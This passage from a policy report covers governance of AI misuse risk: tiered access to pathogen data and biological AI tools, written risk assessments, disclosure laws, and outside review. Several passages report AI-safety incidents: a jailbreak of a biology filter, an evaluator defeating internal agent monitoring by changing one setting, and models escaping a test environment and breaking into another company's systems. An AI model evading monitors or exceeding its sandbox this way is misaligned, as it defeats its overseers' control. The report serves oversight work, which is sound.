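If people can put the missing data back, governments could try to restrict the data instead. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science* in February, recommends that governments and research funders limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The limits would apply only to new data, mainly because nobody can recall dangerous data once it is on the open internet, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

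*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
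| 2 | For viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, traits such as which species they infect and how well they survive in the environment |
| 3 | For viruses likely to infect humans, how easily they spread, how much harm they do, and how they resist immunity and treatment |
| 4 | For viruses likely to cause human pandemics, changes that make them worse than the known natural forms |

Under the proposal, Level 0 would have no restrictions, and the levels above it would have increasingly strict controls, such as access logs, download limits and decoy records that reveal an intruder. The most sensitive data would stay in a "trusted research environment". Scientists would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY, a service for researchers in England, already handles health records this way, but such systems haven't been proven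 for training large AI models.

Bloomfield and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers at an anniversary conference on biotechnology endorsed data controls to prevent the harmful use of AI. Axios makes the broader claim that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. The conference endorsement shows considerable support for data controls, but it doesn't show that so many experts agree on the five levels.

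The framework could seriously hinder legitimate research in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that it might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but it would not give scientists earlier access to data on related viruses, which they might want in the first few days.

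The science behind the levels is also unsettled. The framework assumes that a model needs data on how viruses behave, not just their genome sequences, to learn the most dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If future models can learn most of what matters from published genomes, the restrictions would inconvenience virologists without hindering misusers much. Testing models trained with and without each type of data, as the authors recommend, would show which restrictions are worth having.

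Even if the limits only partly work, they would end anonymous downloads of the most sensitive new data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, wants legitimate researchers to have access but objects to posting such data where nobody can track who downloads it, according to Newsmax.

### How developers release biological tools

Most developers of biological AI tools take none of these precautions. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Are Scaling Rapidly* (2025) found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI models, or about 11, had any safeguards. This widely repeated figure sounds worse than it is, because many of the other models probably have no serious potential for misuse and don't need safeguards.

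A second study, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. It rated 13 of these "Red", meaning high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that 61.5 per cent of the Red tools were fully open, which works out at 8 of the 13. With so few tools, reclassifying one would change the percentage noticeably.

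The study also found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how freely available it was. If developers had weighed the hazard when deciding how to release their tools, the more dangerous ones should have been harder to get.

Until recently, most open tools were hard to use, which was an accidental safeguard. Users had to choose the right tool, prepare the data, write some code and interpret technical results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that general-purpose AI agents may substantially lower these barriers by helping at every stage.

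### Managed access to biological tools

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a system for setting access to tools according to how hazardous they are. It divides tools into four risk levels. The lowest level has no requirements. At the other three, the requirements are stricter for people who want to download the whole model than for those who use it on the developer's computers.

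| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many kinds of genomes or proteins, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
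| 4, high | Learns from genomes of high-risk pathogens and new laboratory data on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

A doctoral student who wants to use a level 3 tool through a host would need little more than a university email address. To download the tool, she might also have to show identification or join a video call, and point to a publication or other evidence that she is a scientist. For a level 4 download, the developer would also check her project, perhaps by looking at the grant documents or contacting a colleague.

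Hosting a model can widen access, because users don't need powerful computers or much technical skill. For example, anyone can use Google DeepMind's hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, and users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can also download the weights. Companies have commercial as well as security reasons for such arrangements.

The checks are likely to be hardest on scientists at new or poorly funded institutions, especially in poorer countries, who may lack a recognised affiliation or a long list of publications. Several experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person rather than an automated system to decide. Some researchers may also be reluctant to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

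Somebody also has to pay for the computers, the lawyers and the staff who check applications. A large national laboratory can afford this, but a university group whose grant has ended may not. Another obstacle is that most journals require authors to make their data and tools openly available. The Paraphrase Project overcame both problems with an endowment and long negotiations with *Science*, which few academic teams could manage.

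The framework relies on licences to stop users from sharing the models they download. A licence may deter a university but won't stop a criminal, and one leaked copy is enough to make a model public. Insiders are another weakness, because a scientist with a real job and project would pass every check.

The risk levels may also be too lenient for general models. A tool like Evo 2 seems to fit the example for level 2, which would let anyone use it through a host and any identifiable scientist download it. But retraining gave Evo 2 some of the capabilities its developers had tried to exclude. Assessors should therefore set the level according to what a user could turn the model into, at least when deciding who may download it.

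Carter and Butchello describe their levels as a starting point. In early 2026, Jaime Yassif of NTI said the organisation would next define a clear set of risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

Managed access is most useful for tools with a dangerous capability that no open tool has. If a new model is no better than one of the eight high-risk tools already fully open, registering its users takes effort and stops almost nobody. The case for restriction is stronger if the model learned from new laboratory data that nobody else has. Carter and Butchello count such data as a reason to raise a tool's risk level. A competitor would have to repeat the experiments to match the model, so the restriction could last longer than the six months OpenAI gained with GPT-2.

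## Writing the assessment down and publishing it

Once assessors have chosen a form of release, they need to record their reasons. People who weren't involved can then check the decision, and the team can revisit it when a better tool or a new threat appears. Publishing the record is a separate decision with its own risks.

### What a usable record contains

For most projects a page is enough. A full record covers nine things:

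- **Scope:** which files and versions the assessment covers, and what the team had planned to release before it began.
- **Scenarios:** who might misuse the work, by what steps, and what they would otherwise use.
- **Evidence:** what the team tested and found, kept apart from what it merely believes.
- **Alternatives:** the other forms of release the team considered, and why it rejected them.
- **Precautions:** what the team changed, and who has to keep each precaution working.
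- **Remaining risk:** what a misuser could still do, how likely that is, and why the team accepts it.
- **Decision-makers:** who made the decision, and what they stood to gain from the release.
- **Dissent:** who disagreed, and why.
- **Reopening:** what event would make the team reconsider.

The original plan shows which files the team decided to withhold. Recording dissent is awkward, but it helps later readers see which assumption to check first.

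A condition for reopening the assessment should be something a person can observe, such as an AI agent running the protein-design model from a request in plain English. A colleague could test that in an afternoon, whereas a condition like "if the risk changes" is too vague to give anyone a reason to act. The team couldn't recall weights it had already published, but it could restrict the next version or warn the companies that screen DNA orders.

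### A real assessment, marked up

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, the October 2026 study of how outsiders can manipulate AI search, includes a short dual-use assessment in its closing ethics section. The researchers had posted articles about a concept they made up, and eight of ten AI search services cited them within a week. The assessment concedes that malicious people could reuse the methods, especially the way of finding out which websites are the best targets. It gives three reasons for publishing anyway:

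- companies already sell this kind of manipulation;
- the measurements are probably more useful to defenders than to manipulators, who can already buy the know-how;
- without the measurements, researchers, AI companies and policymakers couldn't judge how serious the problem is.

The researchers withhold their templates for generating posts and any other tools that would directly make misuse easier. They may release summary data and some evaluation material after a review. The table compares this subsection of about 150 words with the nine items.

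| Item | Present? | What the subsection contains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly | The risky findings and tools, but not the original release plan |
| Scenarios | Barely | "Malicious actors", with no aims, skills or resources |
| Evidence | Partly | A reference to the paper's findings on commercial services |
| Alternatives | Partly | Withholding the measurements, but not delaying or restricting them |
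| Precautions | Yes | The withheld templates and tools, and a review before further releases |
| Remaining risk | No | |
| Decision-makers | No | A promised review, but no reviewer |
| Dissent | No | |
| Reopening | No | |

Some of the missing material is elsewhere in the ethics section. The researchers reported their findings to all ten services, and six replied that they would take them into account. They also avoided health, financial and political topics, and deleted the posts they controlled within four weeks of each phase.

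Some evidence supports the claim that manipulation is already for sale. The researchers paid one vendor $14 to promote another invented topic, and within 28 minutes the vendor had posted on five websites. The researchers had separately found that AI search services prefer to cite four of these sites, so the vendor apparently already knew much of what a reader could learn from the paper. But this was a single purchase on a harmless subject. A vendor might refuse to spread a false medical claim, and someone who wanted to spread one would gain more from the paper.

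The claim about defenders is weaker, because the paper's suggested defences are untested. The paper also names the websites used in the experiments. The need to show the problem's seriousness justifies publishing the figures, but it may not justify naming the websites, and the subsection doesn't discuss leaving the names out.

A few sentences would fill the most important gaps. To give invented examples, the team could write under remaining risk that an amateur could use the results to choose where to post a false claim, but that they would add little for anyone able to hire a vendor. Under reopening, it could write that it will release no further data if one of the ten services reports a campaign that follows the team's method.

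Publication was probably still the right decision. The subsection gives a reader reasons to agree with it, but not enough to check it.

### How openness could reduce misuse

Writing down a risk assessment can change a team's decision even if nobody else reads it, because having to describe who might misuse its work may lead the team to notice a hazard it hadn't considered. Publishing the assessment can add to this effect.

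Publishing an assessment lets outside readers find weak reasoning in it. A machine-learning team might call its model harmless because it only predicts which cells a virus can enter, but a virologist reading the assessment would immediately see that such predictions could be misused.

Publishing a commitment also makes it somewhat binding. A company that has publicly promised not to release a model above a certain capability level will find it harder to do so quietly, and may face a penalty if it does.

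Other companies and governments can also learn from the record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that when one company commits to a precaution, its competitors can no longer easily call it impractical. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), says California's disclosure law is meant to produce evidence for later policies, at a time when acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed.

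These benefits depend on when the assessment is published and who reads it. If a team publishes it on the same day as the model's weights, a reader who finds a mistake can improve only the next release. Publishing also does little about substitution unless competitors read about a precaution and adopt it.

### How openness could fail

The most common failure is probably box-ticking. If nothing depends on the quality of a statement, a busy author will write the shortest one that passes.

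Attaching consequences to an assessment can lead to defensive wording, because an author who fears rejection, bad publicity or a lawsuit has a reason to describe risks vaguely and promise little. A law that fines companies for breaking their own safety commitments makes those commitments more credible, but it also encourages companies to write vague or modest commitments that are hard to break.

The parts of a good record that are most useful to reviewers are often also the most useful to attackers. The scenarios explain how someone could misuse the work, the evidence shows which steps succeed, and the account of remaining risk lists what the precautions fail to stop. A vague record avoids this danger but gives reviewers little detail to check.

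### A public summary with a restricted annex

Splitting the record into a public summary and a restricted annex can reduce this conflict. Suppose testers find a wording that gets past a chatbot's filter for dangerous biology questions. The summary could say that testers got past the filter after six hours of work, that the developer fixed the weakness, and that similar ones probably remain. The annex would contain the wording, the chatbot's answers and the details of the fix. The public would know roughly how strong the filter is without learning how to get past it.

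California's law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), similarly lets a company remove material from its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

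The company decides what to redact, and trade secrets are a broad ground for redaction. A reader of the public version can't tell whether a missing paragraph would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. The clause on redactions doesn't require the company to show anyone the full version, although some developers have let outside reviewers read unredacted reports. Putting hazardous details in an unpublished annex protects them, but if nobody independent reads the annex, there is little assurance that the reasoning is sound.

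The published summary should include at least the conclusion, the general type of evidence, the remaining risk and any dissent, since these rarely help an attacker. If a team has to hide even its conclusion, outsiders have no basis for trusting the decision.

### What researchers wrote when a conference made them

The largest trial of published impact statements took place in 2020, when NeurIPS required every paper to discuss the good and bad effects its work might have on society. The requirement covered far more than misuse. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

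The average statement was 169 words long and the median 138. The shortest said only "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, which the conference allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The rate varied greatly by subject:

| Main subject | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
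| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Authors whose work was closer to practical use generally wrote more, which is fairly reassuring. Even among theory papers, three-quarters of authors made some attempt at a statement. Statements in computational biology papers averaged 255 words, though there were only 12 such papers. But length is a crude measure of thought, and a long statement can still miss the main hazard.

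Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements. Efficiency came up in 30 per cent, bias in 24 per cent and privacy in 19 per cent. Only 6 per cent discussed effects on the media, such as fake news and faked videos. They found deliberate misuse mentioned often enough to treat it as a theme, but didn't count how many statements mentioned it.

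The statements varied widely in specificity. One team worked through the effects of its method on parole decisions, while others named only a broad field. Some authors described only benefits, and others ended a positive statement with a brief warning, such as that any reinforcement-learning method could have military uses. A warning like that applies to a whole field, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether to release a particular paper.

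Some authors also argued that their work was unlikely to help misusers because it improved an existing method without adding a new capability. This argument about uplift may well be right, but supporting it requires comparing the improved method's cost and reliability with those of the earlier one.

The conference's instructions may have encouraged both box-ticking and caution. One page told authors that reviewers couldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, while another said reviewers might reject papers on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which most had spent less than two hours on their statements and respondents tended to see the task as a burden.

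NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. The trial lasted only one year, and authors had little guidance and few examples, so its results probably understate what such a requirement could achieve. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer expectations. Neither study could show whether writing a statement led anyone to change a release.

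### How complete companies' documents are

AI companies now publish two main kinds of document about misuse. A safety framework sets out how a company will assess and limit severe risks. A system card or risk report then describes the tests and safeguards for one or more models.

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

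The gaps match several items in a usable record:

- **Remaining risk:** every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.
- **Scenarios:** most companies scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed.
- **Decision-makers:** it was often unclear who could make the final decision or veto a release, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.
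- **Reopening:** some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

Many companies also wrote in their frameworks that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development. Such a promise is hard to break, so publishing it commits a company to very little.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, borrowed from industries with decades of experience. But a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so known methods could have closed much of the shortfall. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Companies may also have revised their frameworks since California's law took effect in January 2026.

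The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores what AI companies disclose about their main models, provides similar evidence. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall may partly reflect changes in the questions and companies covered. The index also includes disclosures that have little to do with misuse, such as the sources of training data, so a high score doesn't show that a company assessed misuse well.

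Reports on individual models can be more informative than frameworks because they contain results. For example, OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss listed the questions that decided the release and the test scores used to answer them. Readers could therefore dispute the choice of comparison, which they could not have done if the card had stated only that the risk was acceptable.

### What the law requires

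Some of these documents are now compulsory for the largest developers. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rules | Status | What the public sees | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | Nearly the same, plus a registration statement |
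| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Summary of training content | Technical documentation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Safety framework and model reports |

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's copy of the law, its main duties fall on developers of these models whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including risk thresholds, precautions, outside assessment and the protection of model weights. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement addresses the unexplained changes that Stelling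 and colleagues criticised. Developers that break their framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

These companies must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release. The report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require the company to list the alternatives it considered, record dissent or say what would make it reconsider its decision.

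A smaller company with an equally powerful model has to publish much less. Its report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with a website and a way to contact the company. The company could therefore release the weights of a very capable model without publishing any assessment of misuse.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model does one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Cyberattacks count if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who closely directs a model's hacking seems to fall outside the definition.

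The definition excludes information only if the public can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't use this exception by pointing to a competitor's chatbot that gives the same dangerous answer. This makes it harder for small advances to add up to a large one that nobody reports.

New York's amended law, published by the New York State Senate, copies most of California's publication duties, including the rules on redaction. It requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened its registration portal and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. An Illinois law that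 also starts in January 2027 adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Federal law could still override these state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, as of 29 November, the main attempts to override them had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. A House bill would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, but one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

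The European system relies more on officials than on public readers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Every provider must also publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and cyber risks. They can show compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

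The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and issue fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluations. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety requests. Officials may therefore see evidence that a Californian company could redact, but outside researchers have less chance to find mistakes in that evidence.

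Most academic work falls outside all of these rules. Papers, datasets, hacking benchmarks and specialised protein-design tools aren't general-purpose models, and few universities could afford to train a model large enough for the American laws to cover. New York also exempts academic research on AI models at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and the EU's act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. None of these laws would have required the AI search researchers to write their 150 words. For work like theirs, any requirement to write about misuse usually comes from a conference, journal, funder or the researchers' own institution.

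## Having outsiders check the assessment

A team has good reasons to distrust its own judgment about misuse. Its members want to publish, their employer may be waiting to sell the model, and they may miss a danger because they have worked on the project for so long.

Researchers also lack access to some of the relevant knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that data on AI and chemical or biological weapons is often classified, especially data on how states use AI. Realistic trials may accidentally break national security laws or weapons treaties, so researchers often test harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A reviewer with a security background is better placed to judge whether the substitute resembles the real task.

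### What a reviewer needs

Anyone can check a published report for bad reasoning, but these reports omit a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares developers' accounts of their chemical and biological tests with a list of details such accounts should contain. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23.

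A developer's statement that outsiders agreed with it doesn't fill these gaps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as limited, and adds that, where applicable, third-party evaluations "also supported our conclusions". Readers can't judge that support unless the evaluators publish their own account.

SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested gpt-oss, has published the conditions it works under. It asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get, and another without safety training or filters. If it gets too little access, it says so in its public report. It also keeps some test questions private, to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the ones it has shared.

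SecureBio accepts funding for some assessments but never lets payment depend on the results, and it discloses who paid. It chooses the methods and controls the wording of its reports. Developers see a draft and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds details that would help an attacker, and tells readers whether the omissions affect its conclusions.

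These are good rules, though outsiders mostly have to trust SecureBio to follow them. Developers also use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in their own reports, so it may have to judge evidence from a test it designed. Its experience makes it a better reviewer, but it may be slower to notice if that test is measuring the wrong thing.

Time is harder to guarantee by contract, because the developer sets the release date. Outside testers have had from less than a week to more than 20 working days before a release. In a few days they can run a fixed set of questions, but they may not have time to follow up on a surprising answer.

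### Reading the unredacted report

Anthropic removes some passages from its risk reports before publishing them. In the public version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Some outside reviewers can see the full text.

SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio described this external review as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The contents list that Anthropic published includes a section on universal jailbreaks, which work across many different questions, and on how the company fixes them. Without the full text of that section, a reviewer would have to take the company's word for how hard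 the jailbreaks were to find and whether the fixes worked.

Even the full text contains only what the developer knew and chose to write. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges of all kinds, not just attempts at misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters were still off in February 2026, when Anthropic issued the report that SecureBio reviewed. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its next risk report, in August. Someone reviewing documents could have found it only if the documents mentioned it or the reviewer happened to ask about it.

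METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the August report on misalignment, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions. Although this part didn't concern misuse, the reviewers had the same task of judging evidence that the public couldn't see. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the training.

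METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who accepted Anthropic's conclusion would therefore have been right, as far as METR could tell, but partly for the wrong reasons. This matters because a conclusion that rests on a model's limited abilities can't be relied on once a stronger model arrives. In the case of misuse, a model may be safe to release because it is bad at biology or because its filters work, and only the second reason might still hold for its successor.

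METR had judged a conclusion separately from the evidence for it before. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of the February report that rated the risk from models automating research and development as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support that rating. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable. The reviewers thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic sent them a revised version within three weeks of the original.

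Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. A model can read a long report quickly and may catch contradictions, but one that the developer trained isn't an independent reviewer.

Reviewers who rely on hidden evidence can at least tell readers how much it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR couldn't say the same in November, after investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's warning that some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk were missing from the public version.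 Such a warning reveals no secrets, and it shows readers that they have more reason to rely on the first report than on the second.

### Documents, interfaces and assessors on site

Reviewers can also test the model themselves or work inside the company.

| Arrangement | What reviewers can check | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Problems the developer didn't notice or write down |
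| Testing through an interface | How the model responds to their requests | Whether safeguards work on other routes, and how well the company protects the weights |
| Embedded assessment | Live systems, internal records and staff | Anything outside the agreed scope, or too large for a small team |

Most outside evaluators have accessed the model through an interface. This suits testing for misuse fairly well, because a criminal customer would also reach the model that way. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says that outside assessments can help confirm a developer's safety claims, make the methods more independent and supply missing expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

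*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for going further, with embedded assessments that give independent evaluators access like an employee's to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Regulators already inspect nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses on site.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, so anyone was much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

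The second assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. Even on site, they couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to analyze themselves in that time, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

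Both assessments concerned the behaviour of AI agents inside a company, which is also the paper's main subject. Its appendix suggests extending the method to the security of model weights and to dangerous abilities such as helping with biological misuse. The contractor platforms would have been another good subject. An assessor could probably have found the gap in an afternoon by using a contractor's account to send one request that the filters should have blocked.

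The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, but the value of those promises depends on the terms. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. The company could redact sensitive details but not merely embarrassing ones, and serious concerns would go to its board or another oversight body.

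The paper also mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. These might persuade a nervous company to take part. They would also let it hide a bad result, unless it had announced the assessment at the start, because people would then notice if no report appeared.

### Reviewing a university group's model

If screening has flagged a university group's new protein-design model, a virologist and someone experienced in retraining models, both from outside the group, could probably check the assessment in two days each. The group doesn't need evaluators in its offices for months. The two reviewers would read the full record, including the restricted annex, and try the most obvious way around the chosen precaution. They would then write a page on whether they accept the conclusion and whether the evidence supports it. The group should agree beforehand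 to publish that page, minus hazardous details, even if both answers are no.

Finding the two people is the hard part. An American group could ask the committee that the July 2026 policy requires its university to have, although purely computational work is usually outside that committee's duties. Its members will know about pathogens but may not know about model weights. The government's independent review body handles only proposals that funding agencies send it. Nonprofits such as SecureBio and IBBIS have more of the right expertise but probably couldn't review every university model.

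Carter and Butchello recommend that developers of biological tools work with biosecurity experts when sorting models by risk, and that funders pay for the technical projects and workshops needed to develop good practice. A funder could also include a few days of outside review in the grant. At an assumed $1,000 a day, the review described above would cost $4,000, much less than a researcher's yearly salary. Including this money in the original budget would also let the group book reviewers before the paper is finished, when it can still change its plans. Ethics reviewers at a conference usually see the work only after submission.

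### How outside review can fail

A reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle, which makes approval less informative. To take invented figures, suppose one in ten assessments is seriously wrong. An independent reviewer objects to 70 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones, so her approval lowers the chance that an assessment is bad from 10 per cent to about 3.6 per cent (0.03 ÷ 0.84). A timid reviewer objects to only 20 per cent of the bad ones and 2 per cent of the good ones. His approval lowers the chance only to about 8.3 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.962), which tells readers very little. A reviewer's published objections give some idea of which kind he is.

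Tech Policy Press published a proposal for leading AI companies to pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. The money would still come from the industry, but no single company could punish a reviewer by withholding the next payment. The fund would work better if the companies didn't choose the reviewers. Illinois's new law still leaves reviewers dependent on the companies they assess, because it requires each large developer to hire its own auditor.

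Reviews also tend to arrive late. Anthropic planned to publish its sabotage report shortly after launching Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, a month after the report's date. The review of the section on automated research came out on 8 May. A company that hosts its model can still strengthen the filters after a late review. For open weights, the review has to come before the release, and the developer has to be willing to postpone the release.

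Qualified reviewers are scarce, and embedded assessments could make the shortage worse. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation organisations might have to take staff away from testing models before release. This could be a bad trade for preventing misuse, since evaluators use that testing to look for dangerous biological and hacking skills. Standard contracts would save some time, though less than good screening would.

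Finally, each reviewer is one more person who could leak the hazardous information. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of a leak from the team would be about 1 per cent with two reviewers and about 5 per cent with ten. This is a reason to keep the team small and to let reviewers read the annex on the developer's computers instead of emailing them a copy. The European Central Bank's inspectors already work in lockable offices at the banks they examine, with read-only access to relevant systems. Some senior American bank examiners must also wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised.

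A confidentiality agreement may not protect reviewers' records from a court order. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, for example. Reviewers can prepare by agreeing to ask for confidential treatment if a court demands their records, and by keeping dangerous details out of their notes.

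## Judging whether review changes research and release decisions

Correctly identifying a hazard reduces misuse only if the team changes its plans in response, for example by leaving a capability out of a model, restricting who can download it or deciding not to publish. In the formula for partial protection, c is the share of noticed hazards that lead the team to change the release.

### What counts as a change

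If a reviewer warns a university group that its protein-design model could help someone alter a virus, the group could add a paragraph about misuse to its paper, retrain the model without the viral data, or make users register before downloading the weights. The paragraph may help readers, but a misuser would still get the same model. Only a change to the methods, data, access or release can hinder misuse.

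The change also has to result from the review. Researchers often revise projects for their own reasons, and this group might have planned to register users all along. Comparing the release with the group's original plan would show whether it had. Measuring the effect of review in general would require comparing reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones, and the main studies of AI review have no such comparison group.

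### Flagged papers at ICLR
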